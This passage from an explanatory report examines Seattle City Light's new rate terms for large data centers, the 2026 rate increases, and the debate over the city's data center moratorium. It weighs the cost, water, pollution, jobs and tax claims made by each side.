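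Some utilities protect themselves with minimum bills. Tacoma Power's *Schedule NLL* (2025), which covers new large loads below 10 average megawatts, requires customers to pay demand charges on at least 60 percent of their contracted demand, even if they use less.

Better forecasts would also help, but data centers' electricity demand is hard to predict. In a February 2025 report, Koomey Analytics and the Bipartisan Policy Center cautioned against overly aggressive projections, according to a presentation from NARUC, the national association of state utility regulators. The report's reasons were that AI's growth is unpredictable and that its equipment may become more efficient.

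### City Light's terms for large data centers

City Light's New Large Data Center Load Policy covers any data center that requests new or expanded service of 10 MVA or more. According to Seattle City Light, it has four parts:

- Large data centers form a separate rate class, meaning a group of customers who pay under the same price schedule. Their rates are higher than other customers' because they reflect the incremental cost of buying and delivering the extra power.
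- The data center must sign a service agreement that makes it financially responsible for infrastructure and related costs for the life of the contract.
- It waits in a queue until the power supply and infrastructure are in place.
- It must invest in conservation and reduce its electricity use when demand peaks.

The service agreement in the April proposal would address stranded costs by requiring the customer to pay upfront for all new infrastructure, which was already City Light's practice, and to cover the cost of any agreements the utility made to supply it. In the earlier example, the upfront payment would eliminate the $45 million loss on the substation, and the customer would cover the $26 million a year on the power contract.

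How well this protects other customers depends on the contract. If City Light bought power for 20 years but the data center signed a 10-year service agreement, other customers would carry the risk for the second decade. A bankrupt owner might also be unable to pay, so City Light would need a deposit or a guarantee from a parent company. City Light's summary of the policy gives no contract length and does not mention deposits or guarantees. These terms matter particularly for colocation companies, which could lose their own tenants and still owe the utility money.

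The queue may discourage developers as much as the price does. Before City Light can connect them, it has to find the power and possibly wait for new transmission, which could take years. A developer in a hurry might choose a utility that has power available now, even at a higher price. The queue also protects reliability, because City Light does not have to connect a large customer before it can supply the power.

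Curtailment, a required cut in electricity use when the grid is short of power, could make data centers much cheaper to serve. Supply needed only on a few very cold days is expensive because it sits idle the rest of the year. If a 50 MW data center can drop to 30 MW on those days, City Light needs 20 MW less capacity for the winter peak. The utility already has a voluntary program for large customers, developed after emergency conditions over the Martin Luther King Jr. holiday weekend in January 2024. It has not published how much a data center would have to cut, for how long or how often.

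City Light also considered applying the policy more widely. Its April slides listed three options: all large new or expanding businesses, all data centers, or only new and expanding data centers. City Light chose the last, which the slides described as less common but suitable for Seattle. A new factory that needs 15 MVA can therefore stay on ordinary rates, although City Light would have to buy the same expensive power for it. The narrower rule is easier to defend politically than on cost grounds, but it avoids penalizing existing businesses that move from gas to electricity, a switch the city wants to encourage.

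Brattle describes several other approaches that utilities were using in September 2025. Portland General Electric was serving its largest customers under an existing price schedule, Ameren Missouri was adding requirements to its existing rate for customers of 100 MW or more, and Duke Energy Indiana had negotiated a special agreement with Meta. Seattle's 10 MVA threshold is about a tenth of Ameren's, which is sensible for a smaller utility.

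### What a large data center would pay

No price per megawatt-hour is public for the new class created by Council Bill 121231, the rate ordinance. The advisory panel's papers list proposed 2027 rates for homes and ordinary businesses. For large data centers, they describe only rates based on the "marginal cost," or incremental cost, of serving the new load. That cost depends on what power City Light can find when a developer applies, so two data centers could pay different prices.

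The ordinary rates give a useful baseline. Without the new policy, a large data center would probably pay the "High Demand" rates, which City Light already charges its biggest customers. The proposed charges for 2027 are:

| High Demand charge | Proposed 2027 rate |
|---|---|
| Energy at peak times | 12.04 cents per kWh |
| Energy at off-peak times | 6.02 cents per kWh |
| Highest demand at peak times | $5.70 per kW |
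| Highest demand at off-peak times | $0.33 per kW |
| Base service charge | $347.13 per day |

A data center that runs constantly, with half its hours at each energy price, would pay about 9.8 cents per kWh, or $98 per MWh. A 20 MW site would pay about $17 million a year at that rate, or about $26 million at the incremental cost of $150 per MWh used in the earlier example.

Existing data centers stay on ordinary rates unless they request an expansion of 10 MVA or more. One data center among the utility's example customers paid about $984,000 a month in 2026, which suggests a load of roughly 15 MW. The policy would cover a new site of that size, but it doesn't cover this one because it already exists. Under the April proposal, an existing site that expanded would pay higher rates only on the new load.

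Staff told the panel in April that they did not believe residential customers were subsidizing large businesses. They added that it would be "not fair" and "not right" for new large loads to benefit from decades of investment by existing customers. But that argument would apply to any new large business, not only data centers.

### Sites between 10 and 20 MVA, and sites outside Seattle

The electricity terms start at half the moratorium's threshold and also apply outside Seattle, so they cover some sites that the moratorium does not block:

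| Proposal | Does Seattle's moratorium block it? | Do the new electricity terms apply? |
|---|---|---|
| New 8 MVA site in Seattle | No | No |
| New 15 MVA site in Seattle | No | Yes |
| Existing Seattle site adding 12 MVA | No | Yes |
| New 25 MVA site in Seattle | Yes | Yes, if it can be built later |
| New 25 MVA site in City Light's part of Tukwila | No | Yes |

A developer could try to stay below both thresholds. An existing site could request 9 MVA one year and another 9 MVA later, growing by 18 MVA without any single request reaching 10 MVA. The April proposal also covered "growth of 10+ MW," which might have included this case, but City Light's current summary mentions only new or expanded service. Tacoma's 12-month rule would apply to growth within one year. City Light may have a similar rule in its detailed terms, and it would at least know about each request in advance.

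The policy's main advantage over the moratorium is that it also covers data centers outside Seattle. If those just outside the city paid lower rates, companies could move across the city line and leave the cost with the same ratepayers.

### When City Light began work on the policy

City Light was drafting the policy at least eight months before the email campaign. On August 1, 2025, Craig Smith, then the utility's chief customer officer, told a council committee that a draft large-load policy was in development and should reach the council in December. This comes from Citizen Portal's *Seattle City Light proposes lower 2026–27 conservation target* (2025), an AI-generated summary of the meeting, so the exact wording may be unreliable, but the date fits with what came before and after it.

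City Light had good reason to start by then. It received 14 requests to connect large loads in 2024 and 2025, and none from 1993 through 2023, according to its April slides. It also had a nearby model in Tacoma's separate rate class.

The draft missed its December target, but it was nearly ready for the mayor's office when Kim disclosed the five proposals. "This cannot go back to the ratepayer," Andy Strong said in the version carried by The Spokesman-Review. The rest of the process overlapped with the campaign:

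| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| April 16 | City Light took the policy to the mayor's office, on the day the letter campaign began |
| April 22 | Staff told the advisory panel that the mayor's office had approved including it in the rate ordinance |
| April 28 | Staff presented the full rate ordinance to the mayor's executive team |
| June 17 and July 1 | A council committee discussed Council Bill 121231 |
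| July 15 | The bill returned to the committee |
| July 21 | The full council passed it unanimously |

The committee dates come from Seattle Channel's *2026/2027 Parks and City Light Committee* (2026). Seattle City Light told the panel that it had won approval for the rate increases and policy changes and had briefed the mayor, according to its May 4 minutes (Seattle City Light, 2026). In the moratorium ordinance, the Seattle City Council (2026) also anticipated a separate rate for large new customers, which it expected to consider in June.

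The campaign could have made officials approve the policy faster or made it politically harder to weaken. It may also have influenced the choice to single out data centers. It can't have prompted the basic idea of charging large customers the incremental cost, because the emails started long after the utility began drafting the policy.

### The 9.5 percent increases

The same ordinance raises rates by an average of 9.5 percent in 2027 and again in 2028, or about 20 percent in total. KIRO 7's *Council approves 9.5% Seattle City Light rate hikes* (2026) reports that the average customer will pay about $10 more a month each year. Councilmember Debora Juarez said Seattle would still have some of the lowest electricity rates of any major American city.

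City Light plans further increases of 7 to 11 percent a year from 2029 to 2032. If it carries them out, average rates in 2032 will be 57 to 82 percent higher than in 2026.

The effect varies by home because the utility is also raising its fixed monthly charge, from $12 in 2026 to $23.55 in 2028. An apartment with gas heating and a $39 monthly bill would pay about $53 by 2028, over a third more. A house with a $170 bill would pay about $195, or 15 percent more. Large customers in the downtown network, including data centers, would see average increases of 7.3 and 8.1 percent, although they pay more than similar customers elsewhere in the city.

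Seattle City Light gives three main reasons for the increases:

- **Inflation.** The price of electrical parts and materials rose by nearly 39 percent between 2020 and 2025, including 93 percent for wire and cable.
- **Aging equipment.** The utility needs to replace underground cables and transformers and overhaul generators at its dams.
- **Growing demand.** The utility needs to pay for new wind, solar and batteries, on-demand power plants and more transmission lines.

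Labor costs deserve more prominence than that account gives them. In March, staff told the advisory panel that the largest change since the previous rates was in operations and maintenance, particularly wages and inflation. Recent labor agreements had raised some workers' pay by 20 to 35 percent, mostly to match market wages and fill vacancies, and the old rates had not fully covered the raises. In June, Seattle City Light (2026) did list rising wages among its cost pressures, along with tariffs and supply chain disruptions.

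The Skagit dams are another cost. City Light agreed to a $1.5 billion settlement with three tribes to keep operating them, and the agreement estimated the effect on rates at 0.5 percent a year from 2027 to 2032. The utility's director of natural resources told The Center Square that this estimate left out much of the eventual cost. For one $979 million part of the settlement, the rates so far cover only design work.

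Data centers contribute slightly and indirectly to the increases. City Light does not mention them in its July explanation, but in a draft of its strategic plan it listed data centers and electric vehicles as the main causes of growth in electricity demand, and said that growth was pushing up the cost of power. The utility is therefore raising some money to prepare for demand that includes data centers, but it has not published how much.

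The five large proposals did not cause the increases. The companies had only made inquiries by April, when City Light was already presenting the 9.5 percent figure. The ten-year growth forecast of 13 percent equals only about 145 average megawatts, after savings from efficiency programs and rooftop solar, and the five proposals alone could have used more than that. Customers would still pay for the labor settlements, old cables and dam agreements even if every new data center were rejected.

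The most direct relief for low-income households comes from a separate law that Wilson signed on July 17. Starting in January 2027, it makes 31,000 more households eligible for a 60 percent discount on their bills, according to *Meeting Seattle's Electricity Needs While Delivering on Affordability* (Seattle Mayor's Office, 2026). Only about a third of households that already qualified were enrolled.

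### Research on data centers and household bills

Research from 2025 gives evidence both that growing demand lowers electricity prices and that data centers raise them. These findings conflict less than they seem to because the studies measure different things.

In *Factors Influencing Recent Trends in Retail Electricity Prices in the United States* (2025), Wiser and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory compared states between 2019 and 2024. After adjusting for inflation, average prices tended to fall in the states where electricity use grew fastest. An extra 10 percent of growth was associated with a price about 0.6 cents per kWh lower, probably because utilities spread the fixed cost of their power plants and wires over more sales. Brattle, which worked with the laboratory on its retail price research, also provides evidence on how utilities can protect other customers.

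This is good evidence that growth in electricity demand doesn't always raise prices. It is weaker evidence about household bills, because a state's average price can fall when large customers on low rates make up more of its sales, even if household rates don't fall. The data also cover a period when many utilities still had spare capacity, and the researchers cautioned that growth might not keep lowering prices.

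The best-known evidence on the other side comes from PJM, the grid operator for all or part of 13 eastern states and Washington, DC. PJM holds auctions in which power plants bid to be available when demand is high, and utilities pass the cost on to customers. Monitoring Analytics, PJM's independent market monitor, estimated in 2025 that existing and forecast data centers had added $9.3 billion, or 174 percent, to the cost of the auction for 2025–26. Prices rose so sharply because new power plants could not come online quickly enough to meet the expected demand.

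An earlier study for Virginia's legislature found evidence for both views. In *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024), the Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission concluded that existing rates allocated costs to data centers appropriately. But it estimated that growth in demand could add $14 to $37 a month, before inflation, to a typical Dominion Energy household's bill by 2040.

Seattle is not part of PJM and has no equivalent auction, so scaling down the $9.3 billion would not give a valid estimate for the city. But Seattle's supply is tight, and new power costs more than power from the old dams. If large data centers paid ordinary rates, Seattle would be closer to PJM's situation than to that of a state with spare power plants. Under City Light's new terms, the data centers should pay most of the direct cost instead.

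Those terms cannot protect Seattle from costs caused by data centers that other utilities serve, because City Light has no contract under which to charge them. City Light buys power on the regional wholesale market in dry years, so demand anywhere in the Northwest can raise its costs. City Light's *Strategic Plan 2027-2032* cites a projection that the region's demand will grow by 30 percent over the next decade, partly because of "expanding digital demand," and warns of possible shortages during extreme cold by 2030. A data center that leaves Seattle for another Northwest utility could still make Seattle's electricity more expensive.

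### The claim about Portland

City Light's April slides give a way to test Jake Douglas's testimony that home electricity bills in Portland had risen by 50 percent, almost entirely because of data centers. They list residential rate increases at six Northwest utilities, which compound to the following totals:

| Utility | Combined increase, 2023–2026 |
|---|---|
| Puget Sound Energy | 39% |
| Portland General Electric | 37% |
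| Tacoma Power | 22% |
| Seattle City Light | 19% |
| Snohomish PUD | 16% |
| Avista (Washington) | 15% |

Portland General Electric, one of two utilities that serve the city, raised its rates by 7 percent in 2023, 18 percent in 2024, 5.5 percent in 2025 and 2.8 percent in 2026. The slides also give an average increase of 10.2 percent a year, but that matches only the first three years, and the average for all four is 8.3 percent. Douglas's 50 percent could still be right if he counted from before 2023, and bills can rise faster than rates if people use more electricity.

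The second half of the claim, that data centers caused almost all of the increase, is harder to support. Data centers have grown quickly around Hillsboro, in Portland General Electric's territory, and the utility was serving its largest customers under an existing price schedule as late as September 2025. Some of the cost of serving data centers could have reached households. But utilities' costs have also risen because of inflation, wildfire protection and cleaner power. Puget Sound Energy, which serves many of Seattle's suburbs, raised its residential rates slightly more over the same four years, so an increase of this size is not by itself evidence that data centers caused it. To support this part of the claim, Douglas would have needed a breakdown of Portland General Electric's costs.

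## Water, pollution, jobs and taxes

Electricity was the main objection to the proposed data centers, but residents also told the council that the centers would use up water, pollute the air and bring few jobs. Technology companies and critics of the moratorium replied that data centers create work and pay a lot of tax. Many of the figures used by both sides come from much bigger sites or much smaller towns, so they are less relevant to buildings of 20 to 120 MW in a large city with a mild climate.

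### How much water cooling takes

Data centers remove server heat in two main ways. In evaporative cooling, warm water from the building runs through a tower, where some of it evaporates and carries heat away, so the operator has to keep adding water. In a closed loop, the same water circulates between the server rooms and a chiller, which releases the heat to the outside air through coils and fans. This uses almost no new water but more electricity, especially on hot days.

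The term "closed loop" can be misleading, because some data centers cool a sealed indoor loop with an evaporative tower outside. A developer's promise to use a closed loop means much more if it covers the whole cooling system.

It is possible to estimate the most water an evaporative site would need. Evaporating one gallon removes about 2.55 kilowatt-hours of heat, and a constant load of 1 MW produces 24,000 kilowatt-hours a day:

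24,000 ÷ 2.55 ≈ 9,400 gallons a day

Operators also have to flush some water out of the towers before minerals build up, which adds roughly a third and brings the total to about 12,500 gallons a day per megawatt. Seattle's water system delivers about 120 million gallons a day on average, so the Seattle proposals compare as follows:

| Load | Water if evaporation removes all the heat | Share of Seattle's average supply |
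|---|---|---|
| 20 MW (the moratorium's threshold) | 250,000 gallons a day | 0.2% |
| 120 MW (the largest single proposal) | 1.5 million | 1.3% |
| 249 MW (the three proposals left in late May) | 3.1 million | 2.6% |
| 369 MW (all five) | 4.6 million | 3.8% |

These estimates are high because they assume full load and evaporative cooling in every hour of the year, but they are still useful for checking people's claims. KIRO 7 reported that the council's legislation put a data center's possible water use at 300,000 gallons a day. That matches the estimate for a site of about 24 MW with evaporative cooling, so it is reasonable for a building just above the threshold.

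Two national claims about water use apply poorly to Seattle. The Seattle Mayor's Office quoted the AI Now Institute's claim that a single data center can consume as much water as a city of 50,000 people. At 100 gallons per person per day, that is 5 million gallons a day, which would take a site of about 400 MW, larger than all five Seattle proposals combined. Thomas Meyer of Food & Water Watch told the land use committee that US data centers could use up to 720 billion gallons a year for cooling alone, according to the Seattle City Council transcript. But cooling every data center in the world by evaporation in 2024 would have taken only about 220 billion gallons. Meyer's figure must describe a far larger future industry or include water that power plants use.

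DataBank, a colocation company, reports far lower water use at its closed-loop data center in Tukwila. It told the South Seattle Emerald that the site uses about 50,000 gallons a year, or 137 a day, all for sinks, toilets and similar fixtures. The company said it still cools its servers with the water it put in when the site opened in 2000. Burkhard Englert, who chairs the computer science department at Seattle University, said this was consistent with a well-built closed loop. He also called the company's account "legitimately informative but self-interested," because it could suggest that the whole industry uses little water.

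In South Seattle Emerald's *What AI Data Centers Could Mean for South Seattle Communities* (2026), Audrey Wang Gosselin, an electrical engineer on 350 Seattle's board, wrote that closed-loop systems are not standard because they are expensive and complex. Her examples were a Microsoft system in Quincy, in central Washington, and a plant that Elon Musk promised for Memphis at an estimated $200 million. Both involve treating water so that data centers can reuse it, which is a bigger undertaking than filling a sealed loop once. DataBank's site suggests that an ordinary closed loop is affordable, at least at a small scale.

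Seattle's outside air is also cool enough for much of the year to provide most of the cooling without evaporation or heavy use of chillers. Newer AI servers often have liquid running directly to the chips, and that liquid can stay warm enough for outdoor air to cool it even in summer. A closed loop needs extra electricity mostly in hot weather, while demand on City Light peaks in winter. A rule against evaporative cooling would therefore cost a developer less in Seattle than in Phoenix, and would resolve most of the concern about water.

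Some companies offer voluntary commitments instead. Liz Schwab, who works on data center development at Google, told FOX 13 Seattle that the company aims by 2030 to replenish 120 percent of the fresh water it consumes. Replenishment usually means paying for projects that save or restore water. A project in another river basin, or one that saves water in winter, would not help Seattle in August. Councilmember Eddie Lin replied that a company willing to make such a commitment voluntarily should not object to a requirement.

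### The 2026 drought and the city's water analysis

Several people who testified in May cited the statewide drought emergency declared on April 8. According to the Washington Department of Ecology's *Statewide drought declared due to dismal snowpack* (2026), precipitation from October to February was 104 percent of normal, but too much of it fell as rain, leaving about half the usual snowpack, which feeds rivers through the dry summer as it gradually melts. This was the fourth year in a row with a drought declaration in at least part of the state, and researchers expect low-snow years to become the norm by the 2050s.

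According to the same announcement, the water utilities of Seattle, Tacoma and Everett had planned for drought early in the winter and expected no impact on their customers. Gosselin told the committee that data centers would take fresh water from farmers and fisheries. Seattle gets its water from the Cedar and Tolt rivers, on the wet side of the Cascades, so a data center in SoDo would not take any from farms in the Yakima Valley. It could leave less for salmon in those two rivers, particularly in late summer, when their flow is low and evaporative towers use the most water. In 2026 the drought probably affected City Light's dams more than the city's water supply.

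Under the City of Seattle ordinance, Seattle Public Utilities was supposed to produce an analysis, proposed policies and rates by October 30 that would keep data centers from raising other customers' water bills. It also had to consider cooling with non-potable water, such as treated wastewater. The city is not known to have published any of this as of early December.

The analysis would be most useful if it estimated water use on a hot day in August, since an annual average would hide the summer peak. It should also cover sewers, because the water that operators flush out of cooling towers contains concentrated minerals and treatment chemicals. A late analysis makes no difference to projects that the moratorium blocks, but it matters more for Digital Realty and Carlyle, which are designing their buildings now without knowing what the city will charge or require.

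### Backup diesel generators

The backup generators at most data centers burn diesel. Diesel exhaust contains nitrogen oxides and fine particles, which aggravate asthma and heart disease. The generators emit some exhaust even in years without an outage because operators have to test them.

Larger data centers have more generators. DataBank has four in Tukwila. In Puyallup, about 30 miles south of Seattle, the owner of an existing data center proposed removing two generators and installing ten, with about 81,000 gallons of fuel storage, according to the City of Puyallup's *Preliminary Determination of Non-Significance* (2024). Digital Realty proposed a three-story data center in Santa Clara, California, with 44 generators of 3 MW each, 132 MW in total, according to the California Energy Commission. The Santa Clara building would be about 575,000 square feet, which makes it a better guide to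 the planned SoDo project than to the smaller downtown one.

A generator tested for an hour a month runs only 12 hours a year, or about 0.14 percent of the time. A long outage would burn far more fuel. Sabey Data Centers advertises 2.5 MW generators at its Seattle-area campus that can run for 72 hours at peak load. A generator that size burns roughly 175 gallons an hour at full power, so three days would take about 12,600 gallons, six times as much as a year of monthly tests at full power. City Light's grid rarely fails for that long, but if it did, neighbors would breathe exhaust from dozens of generators at once.

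City Light's new terms could also lead to more pollution from backup generators. Large data centers must cut their use of grid electricity when demand peaks, and the easiest way to do that without turning off servers is to start the generators. In Seattle the peaks come during winter cold snaps, when still air can trap smoke near the ground. Air permits normally restrict emergency engines to testing and genuine emergencies, so an operator might not be allowed to run them for this purpose. The city could remove the doubt by requiring data centers to use batteries or reduce computing instead. Under its work plan, city staff must already consider limits on fossil fuels for backup power.

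National estimates of the health effects are much more alarming. AI Now's material predicts that pollution from data centers could cause 600,000 additional asthma cases a year and 1,300 premature deaths in the United States by 2030. Totals of that size depend heavily on power from coal and gas. In Seattle the main local source of pollution would be the generators, and their harm would depend on how many there were, how clean they were and how close people lived to them.

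### Noise and waste heat

Cooling fans run all day and night, while generators are louder but run only occasionally. During the South Seattle Emerald's tour of DataBank, the yard with the four generators and the pumps was loud enough to make conversation difficult, but little noise carried past its walls, and the reporter heard no hum from the street. This is encouraging, but it was one visit to a small site. A 50 MW building would have far more fans, and fans on a downtown roof could be level with people's bedrooms.

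Speakers at the May hearing also worried about heat islands, which are areas that stay warmer than their surroundings. A 20 MW data center releases nearly 20 MW of heat, or about 20 watts per square meter when spread over a square kilometer. Sunlight in Seattle averages about 140 watts per square meter over the year, so the largest proposal, at 120 MW, would release almost as much heat as the sun delivers to that area. Wind and rising air would carry most of the heat away, so these figures don't show how much temperatures would rise. The concern is reasonable for the blocks around a very large site but minor for the city as a whole.

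Nearby buildings can use some of this heat. Air or water leaving the servers is usually too cool to heat an older building directly, so a heat pump has to raise the temperature before pipes deliver the heat. This works best when the buildings are close together and need heat for much of the year. GeekWire reported that Councilmember Bob Kettle's example of a data center that heats other buildings was downtown, while Westside Seattle reported that he was talking about University of Washington buildings. Both may be right, because the university owns a group of office buildings downtown.

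A 20 MW site gives off about 175,000 MWh of heat a year. If the owner could sell 30 percent of it, and a new apartment needed 4 MWh a year for heating and hot water, one site could supply about 13,000 apartments. But the pipes are expensive, and demand disappears in summer, when the data center most needs to get rid of heat. The Washington State Labor Council's *Resolution Regarding Urban Data Centers and Waste Heat* (2025) calls on the legislature and state agencies to study free or low-cost heat, and suggests that sharing infrastructure with a data center could make housing cheaper to build. SoDo has few homes to heat, so this benefit is more realistic downtown.

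### South Seattle and Tukwila

The three proposals that remained in late May were in SoDo and Tukwila, near neighborhoods that already have highways, freight traffic, flight paths and heavy industry. The lower Duwamish River, which runs through the area, has been a federal Superfund cleanup site since 2001. Gosselin wrote that the South End has more pollution and childhood asthma than richer parts of Seattle. In Sundberg's report on the May hearings, Rebecca Young said that the city should not treat these communities as "sacrifice zones" without a full study of the harms and benefits.

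This outcome can occur without anyone intending it. Developers look for large lots, industrial zoning and strong electrical connections, and in the Seattle area those are mostly in the south. Once one data center brings in power lines and fiber-optic cable, developers have a reason to build the next one beside it. The Tukwila industrial park that the Emerald visited has 18 data centers close to a residential neighborhood. Seventeen of them report a combined maximum of 80 to 113 MW, at least twice the estimated load of all the data centers inside Seattle.

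Permit reviews can miss the combined effect of clustered generators. An agency may find that ten generators do no significant harm, then reach the same conclusion about the next ten, while people living nearby breathe the exhaust from all of them. Sabey says its campus has more than 90 MVA of power. Backing it all up would take about 34 of its 2.5 MW generators, although operators don't always back up everything.

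The evidence that South Seattle is already more polluted is much better than the evidence about how much pollution a new data center would add. No public study has modeled generator exhaust from the proposed sites, and a data center with clean backup power could pollute less than a truck depot. Still, any added pollution is riskier in a neighborhood with high asthma rates. The spacing rules that Seattle's planners have to consider could prevent a cluster like Tukwila's from forming in SoDo. They would not apply in Tukwila, which had no data center legislation of its own as of July.

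### Construction jobs and permanent jobs

Neil Patel of the Georgetown Business Association told the land use committee that "data centers do not actually create jobs." Schwab told FOX 13 that they bring hundreds of well-paid jobs and a large construction workforce. The two claims differ mostly in what each speaker counted.

Virginia's legislative auditors found in 2024 that a typical 250,000-square-foot data center takes 12 to 18 months to build, with about 1,500 workers on site at the peak. Once open, it has about 50 full-time workers, roughly half of them contractors. These workers maintain electrical and cooling equipment, replace servers and guard the building. "Hundreds" of workers after opening is plausible for a Google campus with several buildings, but not for a single building in Seattle.

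Patel's claim is therefore wrong if taken literally, but his larger point, about land, is stronger. An office building of the same size could hold more than 1,000 people, who would buy lunch nearby and use local shops. If Carlyle's SoDo project has about 550,000 square feet after its recent expansion, the Virginia ratio suggests about 110 permanent jobs on 4.6 acres.

What the city gives up depends on the site. Carlyle had been offering its lot as yard space, which employs few people, so a data center would probably add jobs there. Digital Realty would replace an art and music venue with a building that combines a data center with a lab, offices and shops, which may employ more people than the data center itself. In a weak office market, a developer might not build offices on either site.

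The best evidence for wider benefits is a Brookings analysis of 93 counties that got their first large data center between 2008 and 2024. Over five to six years, private employment rose by 4 to 5 percent, construction employment by 11 percent, information sector employment by 22 percent and real wages by 3 to 4 percent. The analysis is cited in The Seattle Times opinion piece against the moratorium, which the University of Washington's political science department republished.

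Those percentages can't carry over to Seattle, because the same number of new jobs is a much smaller share of employment in a large county. King County has well over a million private jobs, so a 4 percent increase would be more than 40,000, far more than any data center could generate. The analysis also has to separate the effect of the data center from whatever already made the county attractive, such as available land and a growing population.

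Some people who testified were concerned about layoffs linked to AI. Jacqueline Gordon, who works for a technology company, told the committee that AI had given her employer an excuse to lay off hundreds of people. This concern is serious, but blocking a data center in SoDo would do little about it, because Seattle employers can use AI that runs anywhere. Lauren Redfield of Washington AI Resistance raised a risk that does depend on where data centers are built. She cited a Bain & Company projection that AI companies could fall $800 billion a year short of the revenue they need by 2030, and asked whether Seattle should tie its power and water systems to an industry that might go bust.

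### The $1.8 billion in tax revenue

The industry's main tax claim is that data centers generated $1.8 billion in state and local tax revenue in Washington in 2023. According to Sundberg, the figure came from Josh Levi, president of the Data Center Coalition, the industry's national lobbying group. Levi was urging Governor Bob Ferguson to veto a repeal of some tax incentives, and argued that the repeal could put that revenue at risk.

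Sundberg's article gives no method for the figure. The figure probably comes from a study of the years 2017 to 2023 that the accounting firm PwC prepared for the coalition. PwC counted taxes connected with data centers, their suppliers, and the businesses where workers at both spend their wages. Economists often use this method to measure an industry's total footprint. It does not measure what the state would lose without data centers, because many of the workers and suppliers would find other work.

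Two comparisons suggest that the $1.8 billion includes much more than data centers' own tax bills. The state has about 126 data centers and related facilities, according to figures from the research firm Baxtel in PBS's *The Newsfeed*, so each would have to pay an average of about $14 million a year, although many are small. In Grant County, home to Quincy and many of the state's largest data centers, the ten largest taxpayers, seven of them data centers, paid $54 million in 2025, according to the opinion piece. Sales tax on servers could explain part of the gap, but probably not most of it.

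Levi's $1.8 billion figure also excludes the tax breaks the state gives data centers. Sundberg writes that the environmental justice group Front and Centered found that data centers reported almost $200 million in Washington tax breaks for 2025. That is about a ninth of Levi's total, and a much larger share of what data centers pay directly. All $1.8 billion would be at risk only if every data center in the state closed.

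For Seattle, the more useful question is what one new building would pay the city:

- **Property tax.** Local governments in Washington set a total amount to collect and divide it among owners by property value. New construction lets the city collect somewhat more, but after that a valuable building mostly reduces everyone else's share. Property in Seattle is worth roughly $300 billion, so a $220 million data center would be less than 0.1 percent of the total.
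- **Utility tax.** The city taxes City Light's revenue at 6 percent. A 20 MW data center with a yearly electricity bill of $17 million to $26 million would bring in about $1 million to $1.6 million a year for the general budget.
- **Sales tax.** Construction and servers can produce large payments, and operators replace servers every few years. Most of the money goes to the state, and exemptions can reduce it.
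- **Payroll tax.** Seattle taxes large employers on high salaries, so a building with 50 workers would pay far less than one full of software engineers.

A large data center would probably be a modest net gain for the city's budget if its owner paid for the infrastructure it needed. It would not change Seattle's finances the way data centers changed Quincy's.

Quincy, in Grant County, is the opinion writer's main example. Taxes from the county's ten largest taxpayers have risen by nearly 1,300 percent since the first data centers arrived. Quincy has built a high school, a hospital and a fire station. Over the past decade, its residents' property tax rates fell by about 70 percent and its poverty rate roughly halved. Tax rates would be expected to fall when a town of about 8,000 people gains billions of dollars of new property. The fall in poverty could have several causes, including higher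 wages across the state. These figures are a good argument for Quincy to welcome data centers, but they are little help in predicting the effects on Seattle.

### The case against the moratorium

The opinion writer, a critic of the moratorium, called worries about power, water and noise "legitimate" but thought each had a more precise solution: electricity rates that cover the full cost of service, standards for water use, and rules on siting and noise. The city could also have done its studies while still accepting applications. Steve Rubstello, who testified on May 20 from the other side of the debate, similarly argued that developers would stop considering Seattle if the city charged properly for electricity and enforced noise limits.

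This is the critics' best argument, and it is right about electricity. City Light's terms took effect in July, apply to new large data centers whenever they file, and would have protected other customers without a moratorium. The argument is weaker on land use, because a developer who applied during the studies could have locked in the existing zoning, and rules on spacing or design might have come too late. Lin told KIRO 7 that the zoning code did not define data centers, which left the city in "sort of the Wild West." He exaggerated, since building codes, air permits, noise limits and environmental review already applied. But the city did have a gap to fill, and a one-year pause was a straightforward way to do it.

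One speaker at the May hearing rejected relying on regulation. The speaker said that one of Musk's data centers in Mississippi had run gas generators without authorization and that another company's site in Fayetteville, Georgia, had improperly taken 30 million gallons of water. Such cases are a reason to insist on meters, inspections and large fines, but they don't show that rules can't work. Seattle owns both its electric and water utilities, so it is in a better position than most cities to enforce such rules.

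The opinion writer also made three arguments about what Seattle would lose as a technology center:

| Argument | How well it fits Seattle |
|---|---|
| Data centers bring fiber-optic cable that can extend broadband, as Meta's 165-mile route across Indiana did | Poorly. This helps rural areas, and Seattle is already a major network hub |
| Distance causes delay, so clinics and schools far from a data center get worse AI services | Poorly. A signal to Quincy and back takes a few milliseconds, while an AI model often needs a second or more to answer |
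| AI's uneven power use creates demand for new kinds of energy storage, which can also support wind and solar | Weakly. Data centers elsewhere create the same demand, and a few more in Seattle would add little |

The writer thought the poorest residents would suffer most from the second problem, because wealthier people can pay for better services. But AI companies serve customers across whole regions from the same data centers, so a school in Rainier Valley gets the same speed whether or not SoDo has a large data center.

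### Symbolism and the signal to business

The headline of the opinion piece called the moratorium "symbolic politics." Charles Fitzgerald, a Seattle angel investor and GeekWire columnist, called it political theater on GeekWire's podcast (Bishop, 2026, *Following through in Cleveland*). He argued that big AI data centers were never coming to a city as expensive as Seattle. His main concern was what the vote signaled about the city's openness to business. He and GeekWire co-founder John Cook had just visited Cleveland, where they thought leaders were working together for jobs in a way that Seattle's leaders no longer did.

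The two criticisms conflict. If large data centers were never coming, the moratorium was only symbolic and did not deprive Seattle of jobs or taxes. Fitzgerald is probably right that the largest AI campuses were never coming, since they need hundreds of acres and up to a gigawatt of power. GeekWire noted that neither Amazon nor Microsoft operates data centers in the city. But Digital Realty and Carlyle both filed plans for buildings above the threshold, so developers did want to build at a smaller scale that still matters to City Light.

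The signal the moratorium sends is harder to judge. Councilmember Debora Juarez strengthened critics' case when she called the vote "Seattle's position on AI and data centers" and said she would stop AI development if she could. Westside Seattle also quoted her objecting to "using water so people can use AI to make art." In the Seattle City Council's release, though, Juarez said the moratorium "does not stop AI or data centers," and Council President Joy Hollingsworth described it as doing the city's homework before making long-term decisions. On May 20, Hollingsworth had told the committee that the sponsors were not trying to hinder growth.

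No company is known to have left Seattle or canceled an office there because of the moratorium. It may still have had an effect, since companies rarely announce such reasons and six months is a short time. Technology firms choose office locations mainly for the people they can hire, and taxes and housing costs probably matter more to them than a pause on data centers, which most of them would build elsewhere anyway. A permanent ban, or years of renewals, would be a clearer sign of hostility.

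### The services that smaller sites provide

Critics and industry representatives also stressed how much people depend on data centers. The opinion writer listed video calls, hospital records, emergency dispatch and payroll. DataBank's representatives told the Emerald that without data centers people would be "living in the 1980s," and that anyone worried about water and energy should "ban AI, not data centers." Englert agreed that public services depend on data centers but thought the remark about banning AI was a way to deflect attention from the industry's overall growth.

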